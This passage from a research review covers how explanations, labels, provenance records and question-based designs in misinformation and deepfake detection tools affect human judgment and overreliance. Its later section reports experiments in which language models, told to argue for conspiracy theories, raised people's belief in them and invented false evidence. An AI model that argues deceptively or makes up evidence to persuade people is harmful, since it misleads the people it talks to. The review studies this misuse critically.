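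The detector's skill also affects whether a heatmap is faithful. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested this by removing regions from fake images and measuring how far the "fake" score dropped. If a heatmap is faithful, removing a red region should lower the score more than removing a blue one. This held for generators whose fakes the detector could recognise, but for the others, a region's colour had no relation to the drop in score. Across 20 generators, the correlation between the detector's skill and the heatmaps' faithfulness was 0.94. Heatmaps are therefore least informative when the detector fails, and users have no easy way to tell whether the one they see is faithful.

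Heatmaps are even less suited to explaining a verdict of "authentic". *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that they can highlight what supports a prediction but can't show that evidence is absent. An image is usually judged authentic because nothing in it looks wrong, so there is no particular region for a heatmap to highlight.

A different approach is to exaggerate a fake video's flaws. *Deepfake Caricatures* (2022) describes a system that finds these flaws and amplifies them until the face visibly warps. This nearly doubled people's detection of fakes compared with no help, and raised it by 20.5% compared with a text label. *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* reports that amplifying the flaws helped people distinguish fakes from real videos under various viewing conditions.

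These effects are large, but a warped face works mainly as an obvious label, since viewers can conclude that the video is fake without understanding the flaw. If the system amplified harmless details in a real video, that video would look fake too, and viewers would no longer have the undistorted picture they need to check it.

### A sentence that names the flaw

A written explanation can tell viewers what to look for, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, now write these sentences. To learn how, they need many fakes paired with good explanations, and Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *XPlainVerse*, built a collection of about a million images for this purpose:

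1. A model describes a real photograph and writes instructions for two to four edits, such as removing an object or changing someone's expression.
2. An image-editing model carries them out.
3. One model lists the visible differences between the two pictures, and another discards the fake if the differences don't match the instructions. This removed about 56% of roughly 609,000 candidates.
4. A model sees the fake, the original, the instructions and the list of differences, and writes a technical explanation that covers several flaws.
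5. A model condenses this into one reason in plain language.

Raters chose the simple version as better for general users in 46.5% of comparisons and the technical version in 38.3%. For technical users, they chose the technical version in 73.9% and the simple one in 7.5%. They also preferred the technical explanations to ones written by human annotators, by 61.8% to 30.0%. The raters judged how good the explanations looked when compared and did not have to decide whether to believe the AI.

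The explanations in the collection are also better than a working detector is likely to produce, because the model that wrote them had the original photograph and a list of what had changed, while a detector has only the picture that the user uploads. Many of these fakes show little sign of manipulation without the original for comparison. In a separate test of realism, people called the fakes that survived the filter "manipulated" 46.1% of the time and "real" 44.9% of the time. Even human annotators who had the original beside the fake often named different flaws.

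The *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026), a competition built on this collection, found that systems good at spotting fakes were not necessarily good at explaining them. Some explanations failed to name the right object or visual evidence. The organisers leave open whether explanations help users verify a verdict. *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a user study in which three computer-vision experts rated descriptions of ten images. The researchers chose only images that the detector had classified correctly, so the study can't show how people respond to a fluent description of a flaw that isn't in the image.

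Guo and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence that naming flaws can improve detection, although it used lessons before the task instead of explanations during it. Participants judged ten single images, watched a short video about typical flaws, practised with explained answers, and judged ten new images. Some learned about the flaws of one generator, and others got a general lesson covering all five generators.

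| Generator of the fakes | General lesson, before → after | Specific lesson, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Every group got a lesson, so practice may account for some of these gains. But practice can't explain why the specific lesson helped with GPT-5's faces and the general one didn't. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson made people worse (p = 0.015), probably because it led them to look for flaws that those images didn't have. A tool that names the wrong flaw might have a similar effect, though a lesson given in advance may work differently from a sentence about one picture.

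People may also be too quick to see a flaw that a tool names. When crowdworkers in a study by Soprano and colleagues flagged a video from one collection in which only the sound had been altered, they blamed the picture 72.1% of the time and the sound only 1.2% of the time. They apparently sensed that something was wrong and then thought they saw it in the unaltered picture. If so, a viewer who reads that the lips look unnatural could easily "confirm" it in a genuine video.

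Some visual flaws help people identify deepfakes more reliably than others. In Chen and Goh's experiment, people who said they had relied on facial appearance correctly judged 84% of deepfakes, compared with 48% for those who had relied on production quality. The comparison was not controlled, since people chose their own cues and may have mentioned faces when the flaw was obvious. Still, it suggests that an explanation citing blurry footage would mislead more often than one citing a distorted face, since low quality is also common in real videos.

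### A reconstruction of the original

Some tools also show what the picture might have looked like before the manipulation. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool in which a detector called FakeShield marks the suspect regions and writes a technical explanation. A vision-language model turns this into a short, plain reason for each region, adds an emoji, and writes an instruction for undoing the change. An image-editing model follows the instructions to reconstruct the picture, and the user can drag a slider to compare the result with the upload.

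Fifteen people tried the tool on ten manipulated images each. They preferred the simple explanation to the technical one in 65.3% of cases, found it reduced their mental effort in 81.3%, and found the side-by-side view helpful in 69.3%. Twelve of them felt more confident about detecting deepfakes in future.

Narang and colleagues report that participants found the simple explanations easier to understand (p = 0.00000325) but not significantly more accurate (p = 0.30). With 15 pairs of scores, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test they used can't produce a p-value below about 0.00006, so they must have treated all 150 ratings as if they came from different people. The difference in ease of understanding is probably real, but the study had only 15 participants.

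All ten images were fakes, and Narang and colleagues didn't measure how well people detected them. A gain in confidence is not obviously good, because people are already overconfident. The reconstruction is also risky because it is itself AI-generated. If FakeShield wrongly flagged part of a real photograph, the tool would "restore" it and show the user a convincing original that never existed. Unlike a real earlier version of the photograph, a reconstruction is not evidence, because it only illustrates the detector's guess.

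Guo and colleagues' data show whether having a genuine picture for comparison helps. Besides judging single images, people saw pairs made up of one real face and one fake, and had to pick the real one. These faces were wholly generated, so no original existed, and the real photograph showed someone else. Comparing improved accuracy for four of the five generators. But choosing between two pictures is easier than judging one, even if the comparison reveals nothing new, because people have two impressions to go on and know that exactly one picture is fake. Signal detection theory predicts how much easier it should be:

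accuracy with pairs = Φ(√2 × z(accuracy with single images))

Here z is the conversion used in Seo and colleagues' measure of discernment, and Φ reverses it. The prediction assumes that people don't lean towards answering "real" or "fake".

| Generator of the fakes | Single images | Pairs, predicted | Pairs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% | 59% | 62.0% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% | 71% | 67.5% |
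| GRAM-HD | 72.8% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0% | 95% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 75.1% | 83% | 80.8% |

The figures are for the group that later took the general lesson, measured before the lesson. The measured scores are close to the predictions, so the task itself can explain most of the advantage. Users of a real tool wouldn't get this advantage, because nobody can promise them that exactly one of the two pictures is fake.

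### Provenance records and labels about origin

Heatmaps, sentences and reconstructions all depend on a detector's guess from the pixels. A provenance record instead documents a file's history. A camera or editing program records how it made or changed the file, computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents, and signs both with a secret key. Software on the viewer's side recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If someone has altered the file without adding to the record, the new hash won't match the recorded one.

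A valid provenance record is much harder to fake than a plausible sentence, but many pictures have none, and a screenshot usually removes it, so a missing record is not a sign of forgery. A valid record also doesn't prove that the caption is true. For example, someone can share a real photograph of a 2015 flood as a picture of yesterday's storm, and a deepfake detector would correctly classify it as authentic. If the record included the date, the user could at least notice the mismatch.

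Most users see only a label such as "AI-generated", which may be based on a provenance record, a detector or the uploader's statement. The label concerns only the picture's origin, but people partly treat it as a judgment of whether the claim is true.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on misleading AI-generated images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one real post containing such an image, with or without a label. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the claim the image implied. Across all label types, labeling lowered belief by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first, "AI-Generated" alone lowered it by 0.14, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, telling people that the image was AI-generated and could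 mislead people lowered belief the most, by 0.34.

The "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on people's willingness to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment, although the first experiment's other three labels did reduce sharing. Every post was misleading, so lower belief was always the right response. The experiments didn't test how the label would affect people's responses to an AI-made illustration of something true.

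*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) included true items but used headlines instead of pictures. In the first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT wrote half of the headlines, and journalists or the makers of the false stories wrote the other half. An "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether or not the headline was true and whether or not AI had written it. A "false" label lowered them by 9.33 points. People don't equate the two labels, but a label that reduces belief in true and false items alike doesn't improve discernment. The "AI-generated" label also affected sharing. Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments did not detect an effect on sharing, but their estimates are imprecise enough to allow for a small one.

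The second experiment, with about 3,000 people, tested whether explaining the label changes its effect. Some people read that AI had only polished the wording, others that it had written a first draft, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label reduced belief only when it came with the last definition or with no definition. People who saw the label alone had evidently assumed the most extreme case. Here an explanation did add something to a short notice, by preventing a mistaken inference.

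A platform seldom knows how much of an article AI wrote, so it might struggle to provide such definitions truthfully. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling harmful AI content as false, not just as AI-generated. That requires someone to check the claim, because AI detectors and provenance records cannot.

### Misleading charts and data stories

A chart can mislead even if every number in it is correct, and a deepfake detector has nothing to find in it. Zheng and Ma (2022), in *Evaluating the Effect of Enhanced Text-Visualization Integration on Combating Misinformation*, tested whether a better layout could make readers notice. They planted one error in each of three short data stories:

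- In a story about COVID-19 in Brazil, the text stated that infections were falling while the line chart showed them rising.
- In a story about obesity, a shortened axis made the risk from obesity look much smaller than the risk from smoking.
- In a story about carbon emissions per person, an upside-down axis made China's bar the tallest although its value was the lowest.

The 222 participants each read all three stories in one of three layouts. The first had text beside the chart. The second put the relevant sentences next to the parts of the chart they described. In the third, readers could point at a sentence to highlight the matching part of the chart. The layouts made it easier to compare the text with the chart but did not flag errors, and the study did not involve AI.

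Between 62% and 86% of readers missed the error, depending on the story and layout. Awareness was higher with highlighting than with the plain layout (p = 0.033), but the overall difference among the three layouts was not quite significant (p = 0.063). Moving sentences into the chart helped readers notice the contradiction in the COVID-19 story, but not the two distorted axes. That makes sense, because a reader who compares a false sentence with the distorted bar beside it will see that they agree.

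The text's average credibility rating fell from 5.14 to 4.89 with highlighting and to 4.77 with sentences in the chart, so readers still found the stories fairly believable. All of the stories were misleading, so it is unclear whether the new layouts exposed errors or just made stories less convincing in general.

Of the readers who explained why they had missed the error, 45.21% said they had been looking at something else. Some readers had compared the heights of the bars without reading the numbers on them. One had noticed that the text and the chart disagreed but "assumed the text was correct" and the chart was a misprint.

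## How much effort users put into an explanation

The reader who noticed that a chart contradicted its text, but assumed it was a misprint, had enough information to catch the error. The same explanation can help a careful reader spot a wrong verdict and reassure a hurried reader that the verdict is right.

Liao and Sundar attribute differences in how people judge an AI tool to motivation and ability. People who have both can evaluate the content, while people who lack either tend to rely on surface cues. Given a paragraph with three links, one user may therefore check the links, while another takes them as a sign that the tool has already done the checking. Liao and Sundar list AI novices and people under mental strain among those most likely to trust an AI too much.

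### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is a choice and not an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. People weigh the effort of checking, often without noticing, against what they gain from a right answer. In a simplified version of the argument, a person checks when

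(1 − a) × d × B > C

Here a is the AI's accuracy as the user sees it, d is the chance that a check would reveal a mistake, B is what a right answer is worth to the user, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check always reveals it. If a right answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth 10 cents. If it earns 1 cent, a check is worth 0.2 cents, and few people would check.

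Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in a maze task with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80% of the time. The explanation was a coloured path from the start to the exit the AI picked. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small mazes, which people could easily solve alone, the path made no clear difference to how often they followed wrong answers. In the largest mazes, it reduced this overreliance. The estimated reduction grew with maze difficulty, from 0.16 to 0.92 to 1.74. These are presumably log-odds, because other estimates in the paper are too large to be percentages. If so, the odds of following a wrong answer in the largest mazes were almost six times as high without the path. However, the estimate for small mazes is so imprecise that the difference in the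 path's effect between small and large mazes could be due to chance.

In their second study, some people saw the explanation as a coloured path and others read it as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up". The list was no better than an answer with no explanation, and people who read it followed wrong answers more often than those who saw the coloured path. Robbemond and colleagues also gave people the same information in several forms, but with an AI that was never wrong. When an AI makes mistakes, the form of its explanation can matter because it changes how much work it takes to find them. Colour is probably not better in general, but a route is easier to check on the maze itself than from a list.

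Two further studies varied how obvious the error was and how much a right answer paid. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. The color change also required software that knew the path was illegal. A fact-checking tool that could detect its own errors that reliably would change its verdict instead. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance. Crowdworkers on a flat fee may check less than people with something at stake, which matters for most misinformation experiments.

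Someone scrolling through a feed has even less to gain, and may barely look at the label. The formula also implies that people will check less as tools improve, because a rises.

### Whether an answer can be checked at all

Effort doesn't help if the explanation offers nothing to check, so that d is close to zero. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

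Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and by whether people working with the AI did better than either did alone. People and the AI did better together in all five results with verifiable explanations. They did not in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three, people did as well with just the AI's answer and a confidence score. The match is suspiciously close, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, presumably knowing the results. Their table therefore illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

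Two explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a reader verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld give two examples in which the AI highlights text. In one, the AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a biography that says so, which settles the question if the biography is reliable. In the other, the AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced its answer. The review opens with praise but ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader who looks only at the highlighted words can't tell that the AI is wrong.

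Verification may also work in only one direction. If a path crosses a wall in a maze, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Similarly, a full quotation can show that a meme distorted it, but an article that doesn't mention an event can't show that the event never happened.

Neither paper tested news claims, but together they suggest what to expect from the forms that misinformation tools use.

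| Form | What a user can confirm with it | Expected help in catching a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Word highlights or importance bars | That the post contains those words | Little |
| Counts of supporting articles, written, spoken or charted | Nothing, without finding the articles | Little |
| Written reasons alone | Whether they fit together and fit what the user already knows | Some, for people who know the subject |
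| Links | The facts, after a search through each page | Good, for the few who open them |
| Short source passages beside the verdict | The facts, fairly quickly | Most |
| Heatmap over a picture | Whether that region looks odd | Little, unless the flaw is visible |

The earlier results mostly fit this account. When the AI was wrong, Si and colleagues' participants did better with source passages than with a written explanation, but those given both did worse than those given only the passages. The people given both had evidence to check and spent time on it, so neither the effort of checking nor a lack of evidence easily explains why they did worse. The explanation may have influenced what they looked for in the passages.

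Fok and Weld also question whether following a wrong verdict is always a mistake on the user's part. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, yet the usual definition of overreliance counts it as an error whenever the AI is wrong. They prefer to ask whether the user relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the AI or their own judgment. By that standard, accepting a very accurate tool's verdicts unchecked is reasonable, though the tool's rare errors will then get through.

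### Explanations without content

If some users rely on cues, an explanation might raise their trust without giving a reason. Psychologists call such an explanation placebic. For example, "This post is false because our system found it to be false" is worded like a reason but adds nothing to the verdict. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people trusted an AI's recommendations more simply because an explanation was present, in one case regardless of its quality.

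Something similar seems to happen with news. In *Tailoring heuristics and timing AI interventions for supporting news veracity assessments* (2021), Horne, Nevo and colleagues put one sentence above each article. The generic version said that "our smart AI system" believed the article, or didn't. Another version called the article "accurate and reliable", or the opposite, and a third called the source trusted or not trusted. None of them gave evidence, and the "accurate and reliable" version was little more than the verdict in different words. On new stories about COVID-19, readers judged 84% of articles correctly with the generic sentence and 93% with either of the others. The published p-value for the advantage of "accurate and reliable" over the generic sentence (0.04) comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

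Explanations don't always raise trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't find that written directions made people follow more wrong answers than a bare answer did, and Epstein and colleagues' explained labels didn't raise trust either. In Lim and Perrault's experiment, invented word scores increased agreement when the display showed which way each word pushed, but not when it only shaded the words. People seem to want an explanation to make some sense, even if they don't test it. They can also lose confidence when the content is visibly bad, as they did with the self-contradicting answers in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment.

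### Designs that demand effort

A designer can push people to think more, instead of making the explanation easier to check. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing. Some people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to click to see the suggestion, and a third group waited 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. The AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

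| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, but people still caught far fewer errors than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that they were right on about 72% of correct suggestions with the ordinary explanation and 67% with forcing. At those rates, forcing raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time, although rounding makes that threshold rough.

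People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the AI's influence.

Another approach is to show only part of the explanation and leave the user to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the verifiability account well, because a full path or correction is easy to check and hiding part of it removes some of the evidence. Partial explanations may work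 better when the full explanation is a persuasive paragraph, which offers less to check.

A third design turns the explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Questions helped them recognise invalid statements better than either no feedback or ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who got questions also wanted more information before making up their minds.

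That result doesn't seem to carry over to factual claims. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 claims from the same kind of Wikipedia-based collection that Si and colleagues used. Participants judged each claim first and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. The advice came in eight styles, including a plain sentence of evidence, a step-by-step argument and Socratic questions. Average accuracy rose from 56% to 72%.

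The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 21.6 points and took people 11.7 seconds longer per claim than the plain evidence. Questions took 18.3 seconds longer than the plain evidence but didn't significantly raise accuracy (p = 0.57). Advice with deliberate absurdities raised accuracy by 17.7 points, probably because it still contained the relevant facts.

One of the claims was that Phil Knight had founded the shoe company ASICS, and the question for it was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" This question might help someone who knows that Knight co-founded Nike, but it wouldn't help anyone else. In the experiment on logic, the statement itself contained everything people needed, so a question could direct them to the flaw. This probably explains why the two studies had different results. A fact-checking tool that asks questions would also have to give people the evidence they need to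 answer them.

Sabouri and colleagues gave each style its own five claims, so some differences between styles may come from the claims. All participants judged first, so the study can't show whether judging first helps. Participants' confidence rose with every style, including the questions, so people became more confident without becoming more accurate. The style they liked best surrounded the facts with loosely related detail, and its gain in accuracy wasn't significant.

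Questions may still help people learn. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) compared how an AI had talked to people over four weeks with how well they spotted fake news before each conversation. People tended to judge news better on their own if the AI had asked them guided questions (r = 0.46) and worse if it had given the answer at the start (r = −0.31). These are correlations across what appear to be 48 people, and the AI may have given the answer sooner to those who were already struggling.

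Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design guidance, describes questions as a way to reduce overreliance on AI. It warns that such measures can backfire and need to be tested with a system's actual users.

### Who benefits

Psychologists use a short questionnaire to measure "need for cognition", or how much people enjoy demanding thought. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helped high scorers, and worry that such designs could widen the gap between groups. Their evidence that high scorers benefited more is thin. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct ingredient choices from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, and the four-point difference between those gains could easily be chance. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than ordinary explanations, while low scorers had no clear preference.

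Other studies disagree about who gains:

- In the experiments on partial explanations, people with a high need for cognition benefited more.
- Cau and Spano (2025) found that people with a low need for cognition benefited from explanations of individual predictions.
- Vasconcelos and colleagues found no clear interaction in the largest mazes. In the medium ones, an unplanned analysis suggested that explanations made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition.
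- Epstein and colleagues' explained labels tended to help less reflective people more.

The cost-benefit account could reconcile some of these findings. A coloured path or a short label makes checking easier, which should help people who dislike effort. Cognitive forcing and partial explanations add effort, so they should suit people who enjoy it. Nobody has tested this directly with misinformation.

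*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a magazine article in Communications of the ACM, describes a study of 1,000 students by researchers at Beijing Normal University. Students' general willingness to think hard predicted their scepticism towards ChatGPT's answers better than their desire to find out whether its claims on a subject were accurate.

Knowledge of a subject makes an explanation easier to check and the check more likely to succeed. Fok and Weld describe an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a spot outside the lung. A doctor would see at once that something was wrong, but a patient might not. Professional fact-checkers have a similar advantage with sources, and a published mistake does them more harm, so checking takes them less effort and benefits them more. However, experts may not all benefit equally from explanations. In Schmitt and colleagues'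 experiment, journalists had their highest median accuracy with written reasons, but individual scores varied widely.

Familiarity with the news also matters among ordinary readers. In *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (2019), frequent news readers and people familiar with politics judged articles better than others did, but this doesn't by itself show that they gained more from the AI. Unlike many studies, the experiment also tested the AI's rating without an explanation. On unreliable articles, the rating alone made no significant difference to people's judgments, but the rating with an explanation did. On reliable articles, both versions changed people's judgments, and adding the explanation made no significant further difference.

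People who already have an opinion on a topic are harder to influence. Horne and colleagues compared the COVID-19 stories with articles on climate change and vaccination.

| What readers saw | Climate and vaccination articles judged correctly | New COVID-19 articles judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 72% |
| Generic AI sentence | 82% | 84% |
| Sentence about the source | 83% | 93% |
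| Sentence about the content | 84% | 93% |

The researchers attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. One participant called global warming a lie and believed an article that the researchers had classified as false. But most readers already held accurate views on climate and vaccination, so the AI only repeated what they thought. The two sets of articles also differed in ways other than novelty.

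Corrections can work even when they conflict with people's beliefs. Pennycook and colleagues' "FALSE" stamps reduced sharing more when the headline suited people's politics, perhaps because people had been more willing to share those headlines, so their sharing could fall further. Stamps are also harder to argue with than explanations. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, some participants who saw two conflicting explanations used them to reinforce what they already believed.

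The advice in Horne and colleagues' experiment apparently always matched the fact-checkers' verdict, so the 93% measures only how readily people accept correct advice on an unfamiliar topic. They might accept wrong advice just as readily. A tool is also most likely to be wrong on new topics, because fact-checkers have published little about them and reliable sources may not yet exist.

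## Whether the benefit holds across studies, over time and in real use

Most of the experiments described so far tested one tool in a single session, on items the researchers had picked. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give a better idea of whether explanations help on average, although few of the tasks in those experiments resemble checking a claim.

### Pooled results

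Experiments score people in different ways, so a meta-analysis first converts the results to a common scale, usually the standardised mean difference. This is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.1 is a gain of 1.5 points.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started with 393 articles and kept the nine that allowed a fair comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. The newest of the three is by Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, and covers 27 articles. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

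| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanation against no AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| | AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| | People with AI against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
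| Haag | AI with explanation against no AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| | AI with explanation against AI alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

AI help improved decisions in all three, but explanations added almost nothing in the two that isolated them. Haag's figure of 0.09 is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it falls to 0.05 (p = 0.38) in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and rises to 0.28 in those with the highest. The kind of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.49), whether the explanation scored the features of the input, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the verdict.

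An average effect near zero can include explanations that help and others that harm. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. The pooled scores measure only overall accuracy, so overreliance can rise without showing up in them.

Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether results from systems with explanations differed from results from systems without them, and found no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than comparing the same tool with and without explanations, because the systems differed in many other ways. Results did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments they describe, an AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and photographs of birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds, and people with the AI scored 69% and 90%. Vaccaro and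 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, ordinary readers with the tool will often do worse than the tool alone on claims they know little about.

This research hardly covers misinformation. The pooled tasks include predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, judging whether a mushroom is edible and estimating the fat in a meal. The tasks closest to misinformation are spotting fake hotel reviews and toxic or offensive posts, and Haag's 27 articles include none of the news experiments described in earlier sections. Haag's three kinds of explanation cover highlights and importance charts, but not paragraphs by a language model, links or source passages. Schemmer and colleagues even counted a confidence score alone as an explanation. The near-zero average is therefore fairly good evidence about word scores but poor evidence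 about written reasons.

Results may also differ because some tasks leave more room for explanations to help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on deceptive text. People judged poorly without explanations, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack.

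### What people keep when the tool is gone

Haag excluded experiments that showed explanations only after a task, to help people with the next one, so the pooled results don't cover learning. The few misinformation experiments that later tested people without the tool mostly found that the benefit disappeared. Hoferer and colleagues' readers lost their more critical attitude on the next article, and Seo and colleagues' participants were no better at spotting fake headlines once the warnings were removed. Spinde and colleagues found gains that lasted within a session, but these were in recognising biased wording, which is a narrower skill than judging truth. The four-week study concluded that conversations with an AI reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting discernment.

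People can remember that one claim is false without getting better at judging new ones. The best-known evidence for a lasting correction is a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory that participants held reduced their belief in it by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether such conversations could also do harm. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

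In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The standard version of GPT-4o produced similar changes, 12.9 points down and 11.9 up. People who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, compared with people who heard the case against it.

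The researchers then told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came straight after the deception and with an admission of it, and someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get neither. Participants also gave their last rating in the same session, so it doesn't show what they believed weeks later.

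In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of false claims it made when arguing for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguing against the theories remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. In 14.8% of the conversations where the model was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory instead. These conversations explain only part of the smaller rise in belief, because the model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. The content of an argument therefore affects people, not just the position it supports.

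But accurate claims can still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. A reader who checked each fact against its source would find most true, so links and source passages give less protection here than against an invented quotation.

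The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards, and gave them explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it did so | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

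GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so a developer can build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse. The other three models persuaded people in either direction.

People's willingness to post changed less evenly. After a conversation against the theory, the share who would publicly post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a conversation in favour, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe. Every participant heard arguments, so the experiments can't show what effect a verdict alone would have had.

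### Asking a chatbot about a headline

Early results for chatbot fact-checks were poor. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people political headlines with fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified about 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks didn't significantly improve people's discernment, while fact-checks written by humans did. ChatGPT wrongly called some true headlines false, which lowered belief in them, and when it was unsure about false headlines, people believed them more.

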